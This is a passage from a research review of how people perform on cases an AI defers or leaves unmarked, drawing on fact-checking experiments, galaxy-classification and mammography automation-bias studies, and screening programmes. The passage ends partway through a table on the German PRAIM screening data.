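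## How effort and expectations change on the cases sent to people

Two experiments measured how people handle the cases that an AI leaves to them, but neither compared people who knew about a deferral with people who did not. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that online fact-checkers, who saw only probabilities, worked less when the AI was confident but no harder than usual when it was unsure. In the experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, everyone knew that they were classifying photographs of galaxies that a model had deferred. Their accuracy fell on whichever kind of galaxy made up most of the set.

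### Fact-checking with an AI's probability

The fact-checkers were American adults on Prolific. They judged statements written from Wikipedia pages and could look things up online. Of the statements, 65.4% were true. The AI was OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which had no internet access. People saw each statement with the AI's probability that it was true, entered their own probability on a slider, and then saw the correct answer. Anything above 50% counted as a verdict of "true". They earned 35 cents for each correct verdict, and accurate probabilities improved their chances in a $20 lottery.

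The researchers had adjusted the AI's scores so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated at 70% were true. Someone who always sided with the AI would have been right 73.3% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues describe people's performance with a function, V(x), which is the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing an AI probability of x. To measure it, they had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each in July 2024, always showing them the AI's probability. When that probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own knowledge and searching helped. When it was 81%, they were right about 79% of the time, slightly less often than if they had followed the AI. People did better than the AI when its probability was between about 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range.

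They did worse mainly because they trusted their own research too much. Of the statements that people called certainly true, 16% were false, and of those they called certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to weight the AI's figure properly would add only 0.1 points.

### Why the shape of the curve matters

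Suppose that half the statements in a batch have an AI probability of 50% and the other half have 90%. If the designer shows people these figures, their average accuracy is halfway between V(0.5) and V(0.9). If the designer shows the average, 70%, beside every statement, their accuracy is V(0.7). Showing the separate figures is at least as good whenever

(V(0.5) + V(0.9)) / 2 ≥ V(0.7).

A curve is convex if it never rises above a straight line drawn between any two of its points. When V is convex, the inequality holds for any pair of probabilities, so blurring the AI's figures can never help. The measured curve was low in the middle and rose towards both ends, and a statistical test gave no reason to doubt that it was convex. Agarwal and colleagues therefore predicted that people would do best if they saw the AI's exact probability for every statement they judged. If confident figures had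 made people much less careful, the curve might have bulged upwards in places, and a vaguer figure would then have been better.

This argument depends on V staying the same when the designer changes what people see. A figure of 70% must lead to the same accuracy whether it is the AI's assessment of one statement or the average of 50% and 90%. The wording must not matter either. Under this assumption, the words "AI model deferred" could affect accuracy only through the probability they conveyed, and not by making people concentrate. The experiment doesn't test whether wording matters, because the researchers gave people every signal as a percentage to avoid such effects.

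### Five ways to divide the work

In September 2024, another 2,000 people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies, in random order. Under two of the policies, the AI decided the statements for which its confidence was highest, and people judged the rest. The accuracy figures for those two policies include the AI's answers.

| Statements the AI settles | What people see on the rest | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
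|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% or above 69% | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Below 40% or above 67% | 57% on every statement | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| None | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| None | One of three figures: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| None | 65% on every statement | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions came from the curve measured in July, and all five were within 1.6 points of the result. The largest error was for the policy that showed 65% on every statement. People did better than predicted under that policy, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also slightly easier for people. V therefore depends slightly on how the designer groups the statements.

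After the AI had decided the statements it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest raised overall accuracy by 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is about half a point either way. Since people judged well under half of the statements, seeing the AI's probability could still have improved their accuracy on those by a point or so.

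The version that hid the AI's probability also took less work, because it sent people fewer statements. It took an average of 16 seconds of human time per statement, counting the statements the AI settled, compared with 20 seconds for the version that showed the probability. When people reviewed every statement and saw the AI's probability, they took 45 seconds per statement and were less accurate than either version.

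The AI's probability helped so little because V is almost flat in the middle. A person who has looked up a statement has little reason to change their answer, whether the AI gives it a probability of 45% or 60%. This weakens the objection that withholding the AI's prediction leaves people without help on the hardest cases, since the prediction was little help on those cases in this experiment. Showing the probability also did no harm, unlike showing the bare predictions in the wildlife experiment, perhaps because people can tell from a probability of 55% that the AI is unsure.

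The result depends on where the designers set the cut-offs. People received only statements on which the AI's confidence was below 70%. A hospital that required 97% confidence before letting software decide a case would send its doctors many cases on which the software's confidence was 80% or 90%, and those figures would be useful. When the AI decided none of the statements itself, seeing its probability raised people's accuracy by 3.5 points.

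Combining people's answers with the AI's would not have helped much either. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a formula using both the AI's probabilities and people's answers would be right 75.3% of the time, only 0.4 percentage points more than the best policy in the experiment.

### What the fact-checkers knew about the statements they received

The policy that hid the AI's probability still showed people a number. In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, the plan they registered before the experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) specified that people would see only the share of true statements among those the AI had not settled. That share was 57%, and it appeared as the AI's assessment of all eight statements. The instructions described each set of eight as coming with "a different AI fact-checker", so this one would have looked to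 a participant like an AI that always gave the same unhelpful answer.

The first two policies therefore differ in whether people received an AI's estimate for each statement or the base rate of the deferred set, which is the proportion of its statements that were true. Neither policy gave people a deferral message, and the researchers did not otherwise explain why a person had received a particular statement, so people did not learn that the AI had found the statements difficult.

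Knowing the right base rate made little difference in this case. When people saw 65% on every statement, they got about 64% of those the AI was unsure about right. The curve also gives 64% accuracy for a figure of 57%, and people's actual accuracy with that figure was close to this. Both figures lean slightly towards "true", so replacing one with the other would change few answers.

The base rate matters more when an AI settles only one kind of case. In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues consider a system that answers "true" whenever it rates a statement as more than 58% likely to be true, and passes everything else to people without showing its assessment. Because the AI keeps most of the true statements, people who still expect 65% of statements to be true will accept too many false ones. Based on the answers participants gave when they saw only the 65% figure, accuracy on the deferred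 statements is estimated at 61.2%. The curve predicts that accuracy would be 65.3% if people knew the real share of true statements among those deferred.

Nobody tested this system on people, so the gain of four points is only a prediction. But it is about as large as the gain from the deferral message in the wildlife experiment, and it would come entirely from giving people a number. It also shows that evaluations using archived answers can underestimate a system. The people in the archive did not know which cases the machine would send them, and some of their mistakes came from expecting the wrong mix of cases.

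### Whether people worked harder when the AI was unsure

Agarwal and colleagues recorded how long people spent on each statement, whether they clicked a link to a Google search, and whether they reported using an outside source. In the July experiment, people spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it gave a 50% chance of being true.

This could mean that an unsure AI makes people work harder, or that a confident one makes them relax. The September experiment helps distinguish these explanations, because everyone judged one set of statements with the AI's probability on the screen and another set with 65% shown for every statement. The table gives the change in effort when people saw the AI's own probability rather than 65%. The last row gives a statistical model's estimate of how often people would be right if they relied only on what they had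 found out themselves.

| Change from seeing the AI's own probability | AI below 25% | AI between 25% and 75% | AI above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per statement | 4.4 seconds less | 1.0 second less | 7.0 seconds less |
| Used an outside source | 7.4 points less often | 2.9 points less often | 10.6 points less often |
| Accuracy of people's own information | 2.7 points lower | 0.2 points higher | 0.3 points lower |

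People relaxed when the AI was confident. When it was unsure, they spent about as much time as when they saw only the average, and they used outside sources slightly less. This is evidence against the idea that people concentrate harder when they know an AI is unsure. It also supports the suspicion that part of the deferral message's benefit in the wildlife experiment came from people relaxing on photographs that had no message.

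But a figure of 65% beside every statement doesn't make the AI look confident either, so people who saw it may already have been making more effort because of it. The experiment couldn't show whether they were, because it had no comparison group that was never told about an AI. A percentage may also be less striking than a notice that the AI has deferred a case.

The drop in effort lowered the estimated accuracy of people's own information by only 0.1 points across all statements, well within the margin of error. The clearest loss was on the relatively few statements that the AI rated as probably false. When the AI is confident, it is usually right, so checking less in those cases often saves time without changing the answer. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which more precise AI predictions cut people's effort by nearly 40%, so the loss may be larger in other kinds of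 work.

The overall difference in time is also less certain than it looks. People were 3.7 seconds faster on average when they saw the AI's probability than when they saw only 65%. The difference disappeared when the researchers looked only at the first eight statements each person judged, before anyone had seen another policy. That comparison uses a fifth of the data and has a margin of error of nearly five seconds, so it doesn't contradict the main result. The other two measures still pointed in the same direction.

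### The same people with a stronger AI

GPT-4o was among the best models when people took part in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues have since estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models available in mid-2026, on a sample of 5,000 of the statements. They gave the new model web access and assumed people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
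|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% correct | 86.4% correct |
| People judge every statement and see the AI's probability | 74.1% correct | 83.0% correct |
| AI defers in the best way | 75.7% correct | 86.7% correct |
| Share of statements deferred | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, having people judge every statement would be less accurate than using the AI alone. The best policy would still send people about one statement in seven, but this would raise overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Most of the deferred statements would be close to the cut-offs, where people are barely better than the AI. If people were about three percentage points less accurate on the deferred statements than the curve predicts, deferring would no longer improve accuracy.

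A statement that leaves a strong model undecided after a web search is probably harder than one that GPT-4o could not settle from memory, even if each model gives its statement a 50% chance of being true. Some of these statements may have no clear answer. The researchers checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and found that in 12, the official answer was wrong or the statement was ambiguous. For this kind of fact-checking, then, the wording of a deferral message now matters less than whether to defer at all.

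### When most deferred cases are of one kind

An AI that defers hard cases can send people a very different mix of cases from the usual one. Pesenti and colleagues showed this with models trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training images showed the condition. When three standard methods deferred about 10% of all X-rays, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, about one deferred X-ray in seven or eight would show the condition, compared with one in 31 overall. A radiologist reading the deferred X-rays would see collapsed lungs far more often than usual, but most of those patients would still not have one.

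The researchers then deliberately changed the mix, using photographs of galaxies that are either smooth or have visible features such as spiral arms. When they removed most examples of one kind from the training data, that kind's share of the deferred cases rose from about half to about 90% for two of the three methods.

To find out how such a mix affects people, the researchers recruited 300 participants and kept the 226 who had not repeatedly left the browser tab. Each person classified 150 photographs that a model had deferred. Smooth galaxies made up half of the photographs for one group, 90% for the second and 10% for the third. All three groups' photographs came from the same pool, and the researchers had removed unclear ones, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the results.

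All three groups read the same instructions, which said that a model had chosen 150 images on which it was "safer/better to involve a human decision maker" and gave no hint of the mix. Nobody found out during the task whether their answers were right.

In the table, the figures marked "about" follow from the published averages.

| | Half smooth | 90% smooth | 10% smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth galaxies classified correctly | 72% | 62% | 79% |
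| Other galaxies classified correctly | about 78% | 86% | about 65% |
| All photographs classified correctly | 75% | 65% | 66% |
| Share of answers that were "smooth" | about 47% | about 57% | about 39% |

In both uneven groups, people did worse on the common kind of galaxy and better on the rare kind, although the improvement on smooth galaxies, from 72% to 79%, was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy fell by about ten points because most of the photographs showed the common kind.

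People remained nearly as good at telling the two kinds of galaxy apart. With both kinds weighted equally, accuracy was about 75%, 74% and 72% in the three groups. But people changed how readily they gave each answer. When 90% of the galaxies were smooth, someone who judged photographs as the balanced group did would have answered "smooth" about 67% of the time. The participants did so only 57% of the time, as if trying to keep their answers closer to an even split.

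### Why people did worse on the common kind

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a balanced mix. A student who has answered "B" to five questions in a row may doubt the fifth answer and change it, even if it was right. Psychologists call this the test-taker's effect. Similarly, a person who has called many galaxies smooth may decide the next one should be different.

To look for this, the researchers examined every photograph where someone's answer differed from their previous one. In the uneven groups, but not in the balanced group, the new answer was less likely to be right after a longer run of identical answers. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory, and it is weaker evidence than it looks, because people with no memory of their earlier answers would show much the same pattern.

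If 90% of the galaxies are smooth and someone judges each one separately, with the accuracy that people in that group had, long runs of identical answers will mostly be runs of "smooth". The answer that ends such a run will usually be "not smooth", which will usually be wrong because so few of the galaxies are not smooth. By a rough calculation, a change of answer would be right 64% of the time after a single answer and 43% of the time after a run of five. The change in how readily people gave each answer is real, but the runs don't show that an expectation of balance caused it.

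This result is the opposite of the better-known tendency for people to miss rare things they are searching for. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on tasks such as finding weapons in luggage and tumours in scans. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to say they had seen one, although they could still tell targets from other things about as well. If the galaxy experiment had followed this pattern, people would have done worse on the rare kind.

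Feedback may account for the difference. Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after every answer whether they were right. Such feedback teaches them that targets are rare. Without it, people can do the opposite and put too many things in the rare category. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff who check identity documents, gives the example of people who began to call purple dots blue when blue dots became rare.

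The galaxy experiment gave no feedback and asked people to sort objects that range gradually from smooth to structured. A widening of the rare category would therefore explain its results at least as well as the test-taker's effect would. Under the test-taker's effect, people see the galaxy correctly but distrust a lopsided set of answers, whereas a widened category means that their idea of what counts as smooth has shifted. Accuracy did not change between the first, second and third sets of 50 photographs, so whatever happened took effect early, which is consistent with either explanation.

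Medical images may produce a smaller shift than images of galaxies did. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, people who received feedback became more reluctant to report a rare condition. Without feedback, this reluctance disappeared, and people reported the condition slightly more readily, though the change was not statistically significant. Caruso and colleagues describe a similar result, in which low prevalence without feedback did not reliably change how readily novices or experts reported cancerous blood cells.

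A hospital therefore can't assume that an uneven set of deferred cases will cause the same errors everywhere. Readers who quickly learn the outcomes may start to miss the rare condition, while readers who never learn them may report it too often. Most people who receive deferred cases are probably closer to the second group, since there would be no reason to defer a case if the right answer were available straight away.

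### Telling people that the mix is uneven

Pesenti and colleagues propose telling people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but they did not test doing so. If people distrust long runs of the same answer, learning that such runs are normal should reassure them. If their idea of the category has shifted, telling them this might help less than showing them a few clear examples of each kind.

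A general warning that the mix "may be uneven" leaves out which kind is more common. Someone who has called most galaxies smooth could take the warning to mean that smooth ones are in the majority, or that they have been overlooking the others. Giving the share of each kind is more useful, and the fact-checking experiment suggests that people can use such a figure. When participants saw only one of three figures, each the average for a group of statements, they did as well as when they saw the AI's exact probability. However, they also saw the correct answer after every statement, which would have helped them trust the figures.

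Telling people the share could also lead them to rely on it too much. If the group for whom 90% of galaxies were smooth could judge an image as reliably as the balanced group, a galaxy that looked structured to them would have only about a 24% chance of being structured. Someone who wanted as many correct answers as possible should then call every galaxy smooth, which would make them right 90% of the time but mean they never identified a structured one.

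That would be a poor outcome if the rare kind were a disease. Over 150 photographs, the people in this group made about 14 more errors on smooth galaxies than they would have at the balanced group's error rates, and about one fewer on the others. If smooth galaxies stood for healthy patients, the uneven mix would have caused about 14 extra false alarms and prevented about one missed case. A clinic that considered a missed case more than 11 or 12 times as bad as a false alarm would be better off leaving its staff uninformed. A notice that gives the share should therefore also tell people how serious each kind of error is.

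The share must also be up to date. An outdated figure could be worse than none, because people would adjust their answers to a mix that no longer exists.

To test the proposal, researchers would tell one group nothing about the mix, give a second a general warning, and tell a third the exact share, then count the errors on each kind of case separately. They should also include people who don't know that a model deferred the photographs. Everyone in the galaxy experiment had read that the model preferred to leave these images to a person, and some may have concluded that both answers were equally likely for each image. If so, the deferral notice itself led them to expect an even split.

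## Studies of silence without explanation

People in the galaxy and hospital experiments at least knew that an AI had left some judgements to them. Mammogram readers often get less information, because their software marks whatever looks suspicious and shows nothing elsewhere. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) found in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* that readers using such software missed the cancers it left unmarked far more often than readers without it. A 2026 eye-tracking study found an even larger effect. Both studies compared readers with and without the software, so they can show that a missing mark misleads people, but not whether explaining it would help.

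### What a missing mark can mean

The software in the 2004 study, the R2 ImageChecker, analysed a scanned copy of the X-ray film and printed its marks on paper. In earlier evaluations it had marked about 90% of cancers, but it also placed about two marks on the average woman's images, so most of its marks were false alarms. It was meant to catch things a reader might overlook, not to help judge something the reader had already seen. The researchers told readers to examine the films before looking at the marks. A reader who follows that instruction has no reason to change their mind when a mark is missing.

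Newer products add a score. The one in the 2026 study rated regions from 0 to 100 for suspicion and marked those scoring 10 or above, so a region that scored 9 looked the same as one that scored 0. A blank area can therefore mean that the software rated it clear, rated it slightly suspicious, or missed a cancer there.

When the software misses a cancer, it may mark nothing, or it may wrongly mark a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast. Only the first case bears directly on how people interpret silence.

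### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Alberdi and colleagues followed up a British trial in which 50 readers judged 180 women's mammograms, once with the software and once without. The trial found no significant effect on average, but it included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed. The researchers therefore put together 60 new sets of mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. The software had left nine of the cancers without any mark and had marked only the wrong place on another 11.

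Twenty readers from the trial judged the new set with the software's marks. They recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for more tests, whereas readers using the software in the trial had recalled 76%. The new images might have been harder to judge, so the researchers had 19 other readers judge them without software.

| Images | Recalled by readers with software | Recalled by readers without software |
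|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Healthy, no marks (18) | 6% | 12% |
| Healthy, marked (12) | 8% | 13% |

The difficulty of the images explains only part of the result. For seven of the nine women whose cancers had no marks, at least 18 of the 20 readers with software failed to recall the woman. All 20 failed to recall two of these women, though six unaided readers recalled one of them and four recalled the other. Six senior readers later re-examined the cancers, knowing where each one was, and the researchers concluded from their verdicts that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with software and 54% without it.

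The researchers could not assign readers at random, which weakens the comparison. They thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with software were radiologists, against six of the 19 without, though the researchers judged the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications. The readers with software also recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including nine points fewer among those whose cancers the software had marked correctly. That gap was not statistically significant, and missing marks can't explain it. If it reflects a general difference between the groups, subtracting it leaves roughly 16 of the 25 points for unmarked cancers and four of the 13 for wrongly marked ones. That would still suggest that silence did more harm than a misplaced mark, but the evidence comes from nine images.

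### Why readers trusted the blank

Alberdi and colleagues think the readers had learned from experience to treat an unmarked mammogram as normal. Because the software marked so many harmless spots, a missing mark could be more informative than a mark. Some readers may then have searched unmarked images less thoroughly. Others may have noticed the cancer, been unsure about it, and taken the missing mark as a reason to dismiss it. The second group would have been using the software for a judgement it wasn't designed to support, and telling them to look harder would not have helped much.

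These readers had good reason to trust an unmarked mammogram, given what they had seen before. Each set of 60 in the original trial contained between seven and 13 unmarked mammograms, of which one or two showed cancer. An unmarked mammogram therefore had between an 8% and a 25% chance of showing cancer, while about a third of all the women in the trial had it. The chance of illness for an unmarked patient in the invented clinic falls to 4.3% for the same reason. In the new set, however, nine of the 27 unmarked mammograms (33%) showed cancer. The researchers did not disclose that the absence of a mark had become much less reassuring, because they wanted the readers to behave as they had in the trial.

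Few of them seem to have noticed. Only ten returned the final questionnaire, and four of those thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found the marks more useful than in the trial, because there were fewer distracting ones. A clinic could have the same problem after a software update. Paola Clauser, a radiologist who wrote an editorial on the 2026 study, warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system might overlook such a change. She recommends that each institution regularly test its software on its own patients.

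Relying on missing marks also had a benefit, since readers with the software recalled half as many of the healthy women whose mammograms had no marks. Suppose that 4,000 women have unmarked mammograms and eight of them have cancer. At the rates in the table, readers with the software would recall about 240 fewer healthy women and miss two more cancers. The reduction in recalls would be smaller in ordinary screening, where readers recall far fewer than 12% of healthy women. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that relying on missing marks might be cost-effective in some circumstances, and say the implications for patients are unclear.

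### The same readers with and without marks

The original trial allows a cleaner comparison because every reader judged every image both ways, in random order. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) re-examined the readers' paper reports to see which spots they had marked as suspicious. It focused on the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. These contained 82 signs of cancer, of which the software had correctly marked 48.

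When readers used the software, they were 3.7 percentage points less likely to call a sign suspicious if it had no correct mark, and 2.0 points more likely if it had one. Both changes are unlikely to be due to chance. They nearly cancelled out, which explains why the trial found no average effect even though the readers were clearly responding to the marks.

A loss of 3.7 points is much smaller than the 25-point gap in the earlier experiment. One likely reason is that the readers in the trial were new to the software, while those in the follow-up had learned during the trial how reliable its marks were. The two figures also measure different things. The smaller figure covers cases where the software left a sign of cancer unmarked, even if it marked something else in the same breast, while the larger one covers cases where it marked nothing in the whole examination.

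The 2008 analysis also found a problem with counting recalls. In about 13.5% of the recalls of women with these cancers, the reader had suspected the wrong spot. Such a recall counts as correct, although the follow-up tests might start in the wrong place. A misplaced mark could therefore make a reader appear to have found a cancer, which a blank could not do. But the number of these recalls was the same with and without the software, so they probably don't explain why readers did better on wrongly marked cancers than on unmarked ones.

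Alberdi and colleagues object to calling this dependence on marks "complacency". They suggest that it may be unavoidable when people do a demanding task with software that raises so many false alarms, and that perhaps only redesigning the software could control it.

### Who gained and who lost

A third analysis of the trial, *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013), divided readers by how well they distinguished cancers from healthy breasts without the software. This was measured as the share of women with cancer they recalled minus the share of healthy women they recalled. The analysis also divided the cancers into 15 harder ones, which at least half of the readers had missed without the software, and 45 easier ones.

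With the software, the 44 less discriminating readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers. The six most discriminating readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the harder cancers, down from about 40% without it. The uncertainty range for that drop is about 3 to 26 points.

It is unclear whether silence caused the loss. The software had failed to mark 11 of the 15 harder cancers correctly, but when Povyakalo and colleagues checked correctly marked cancers separately from the rest, they found no significant effect on these six readers in either group. The 2008 analysis found some evidence that the best readers also did worse on signs of cancer that the software had marked correctly, perhaps because the marks distracted them, or because they had learned from so many false alarms to discount a mark on anything doubtful.

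The result for the six best readers also calls for caution because they were chosen for their unaided readings, and people chosen for an unusually good performance tend to do a little worse the next time. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this affected their results much, because readers' ability to discriminate was only weakly related to how many cancers they recalled. But the researchers also chose the dividing lines after seeing where the software appeared to help and harm. The gain for weaker readers fits what the software was built to do. The loss for the best readers is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from six people and 15 cancers.

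### Eye tracking in 2026

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested a current AI product on ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each judged 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, the same 60 with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers had deliberately included many cases the AI had got wrong. It had missed 14 cancers and marked harmless spots on 14 healthy women.

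On the 14 cancers the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The typical reader went from catching ten to catching five or six. People don't generally find such cancers impossible to detect, so the AI's failure to mark them did more harm than it might have on harder images.

It is unclear how much of this drop came from silence. The abstract counts all 14 as the AI's false negatives and doesn't separate those with no mark from those with a mark in the wrong place. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that readers searched less when the AI "failed to highlight the correct area", which fits both kinds of error. In the 2004 experiment, the gap was about twice as large for unmarked cancers as for wrongly marked ones, so the proportion of each matters a great deal.

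The order of the readings matters too, because the round without AI always came first. Readers in the second round also recalled fewer of the healthy women with false marks, which raised specificity on those mammograms from 21% to 39%. A missing mark can't have caused that, since all of these images had marks. Readers may have become less willing to recall anyone, either because it was the second round or because they expected the AI to catch what they missed.

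The displayed scores may also have reassured the readers, since a low score beside a mark could suggest that the area was probably normal. AuntMinnie's news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose images had three marks, scored at 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious in her images without AI, but only two did with it.

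Eye movements changed much less than accuracy did. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes on one place) per second with AI and 0.47 without, or about 13 instead of 14 over a 30-second reading. One fewer fixation could matter if it would have fallen on the cancer, but the rate doesn't show where readers looked. The small change is compatible with the other explanation that Alberdi and colleagues proposed, in which readers see the abnormality but persuade themselves to dismiss it. Eye tracking could help distinguish the two explanations by showing how often readers looked directly at a cancer they then failed to report.

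According to Hall, the researchers found changes in visual search only when the AI was wrong. This is hard to explain if the AI's silence alone makes readers search less. Readers can't tell whether the AI is right to leave an image unmarked, so they should also search less when it correctly leaves a healthy woman's images unmarked. The set contained only six such women, so the study may have been too small to detect this. Misplaced marks may also have caused some of the change by drawing readers' eyes away from the cancer.

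AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for images with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Readers had more to check on the marked images, so the difference doesn't show that the absence of marks made them hurry.

### When less looking goes with better reading

Looking less at unmarked areas is not always a mistake. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers et al., 2025) compared how 12 radiologists read 150 examinations with and without AI. With AI, they spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. RSNA, the radiological society whose journal published the study, reported no evidence of a change in average reading time. An average can stay level while radiologists speed up on low-risk examinations and slow down on higher-risk ones, which would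 be a sensible use of the same total time.

The results of Gommers and colleagues and of Taib and colleagues are compatible. If the marks are usually right, readers who shift their attention towards them will find more cancers. The AI had made a mistake on nearly half of the images in the 2026 study, which helps to show the effect of a mistake but greatly exaggerates how often readers would meet one. A clinic would need to know how many cancers its own software leaves unmarked, so neither the 32-point loss on missed cancers nor the improvement across a whole test set is the right estimate for it. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* includes a warning from Gommers and colleagues that relying too heavily on incorrect suggestions could lead to missed cancers.

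### Silence that users could look up

People who haven't learned what a system's silence means may interpret it quite differently. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) built SpotMe, an assistant that follows a person's screen, speech and mouse while they explore data and either helps, asks whether help is wanted, or stays silent. They tried it with 16 people exploring a public website about fatal police use of force in the United States.

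For the first five to ten minutes, participants simply worked with SpotMe. Three of them later said they had misread its silence at first. One took it for delay and wondered, "why is it taking so long?" Another thought SpotMe was lagging or waiting for a direct question, and the third thought it was waiting for a moment to step in. None of the three described the silence as a sign that they were doing well. Two other participants would have liked SpotMe to confirm that they had found the right thing, which suggests that silence did not reassure them.

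The researchers then showed participants a log of SpotMe's decisions, including some decisions to stay silent. Each entry listed what the system had detected, what help it had considered and why it had stayed silent. It might have found nothing useful to add, or had too little evidence to justify interrupting. After reading the log, the three participants described the silences as deliberate, and one called them "a calculated decision". All 16 agreed that seeing these entries helped them understand the system, with an average rating of 6.4 out of 7.

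Participants who understood why SpotMe had stayed silent did not always accept it. One who had wanted confirmation decided in retrospect that it was good not to be "spoon fed". Another understood the silence but would still have preferred confirmation, and a third wanted to instruct SpotMe not to stay silent the next time. Five participants could see what SpotMe had detected but not how it had used this to reach a conclusion about them, such as how mouse movements could show confusion.

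The suspicion of delay also had some basis. SpotMe assessed the situation every 15 seconds, and in the researchers' tests it took an average of 13 seconds to reach a decision. Some silences would therefore have been waiting time, whatever the log recorded about others.

Khan and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone worked more accurately after reading the log. Every participant saw it, so there is no comparison group to show whether views might have changed through longer use alone. The log also described silence as a decision, and people who had just read that description were likely to repeat it. Still, the three accounts show that one person can take an unexplained silence to mean "slow" or "waiting" when a trained mammogram reader would take it to mean "clear".

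### Which silences a deferral message could fill

None of these studies showed one group a blank and another group a deferral message on the same cases. The mammogram studies varied whether people had the software at all. The SpotMe study explained silences only after they had happened, but someone reading a patient's images needs the explanation before deciding.

Even a well-worded message can appear only where the software's score indicates some doubt. In a system that displays marks at a score of 10, a designer could add a warning for scores between, say, 3 and 10. A missed cancer that scored 8 would carry the warning, but one that scored 0 would not, and readers used to the warnings might trust the lack of one even more.

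In the invented clinic, 40 ill patients go unmarked when the software marks only probable illness, and the AI is unsure about 30 of them. Suppose doctors respond as the readers in the 2004 experiment did, catching 21% of ill patients when the screen is blank and 46% when they have no software. With blanks throughout, they would catch about eight of the 40. If a message brought them back to 46% on the 30 uncertain patients, they would catch about 16, still fewer than the 18 they would catch with no software. They would also treat about seven more healthy people as ill, because the message would remove justified reassurance about healthy patients along with false reassurance about ill ones.

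That estimate relies on two assumptions that favor the message. It assumes that people who learn of the AI's doubt perform as well as people without AI, but the clinicians in the hospital study did worse, missing more of the treatments that patients needed. It also assumes that three-quarters of the unmarked ill patients have uncertain scores. If most of the cancers that real software misses score close to zero, the message would appear in few of those cases, and better software or a second reader would do more good.

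Developers are working on mammography software that indicates how far its reading can be trusted. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports that one such system, presented at a radiology conference in December 2026, had a sensitivity of 93%, and that 94.6% of the examinations it rated negative really were. Those figures measure how well the system sorts examinations, but a radiologist could still misinterpret its warnings. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the team behind the 2025 eye-tracking study is using the same method to study what readers do when the AI is uncertain.

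## Observation of programmes where software sorts the cases

In large studies in Germany and Sweden, breast screening found more cancers when software sorted the mammograms, with no significant rise in the number of women recalled for more tests. In San Diego, fewer patients with sepsis died than expected after two emergency departments introduced an AI alert. These studies involved real patients and staff, but none measured how staff respond when told that the AI is unsure.

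### Unlabelled mammograms in Germany

The German study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination, and each could choose whether to use the AI viewer. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used it. The software tagged 59.4% of their examinations as normal, rated 1.5% as suspicious enough to trigger an alert if the radiologist cleared them, and left the other 39% unclassified.

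A radiologist who opened an examination without a tag therefore couldn't tell whether the AI had been unsure and left it unclassified, or had rated it highly suspicious. The radiologist found out only after clearing the examination, from whether an alert appeared.

After adjusting for who read the examinations and how the AI classified them, Eisemann and colleagues reported detection rates of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. Much of the increase in detection probably came from the alerts. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and changed their assessment 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. The second reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

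The software also classified the control group's examinations in the background, so the groups can be compared by label. The percentages and rates below are unadjusted calculations from the published counts.

| Examinations | Sent to a consensus meeting | Recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
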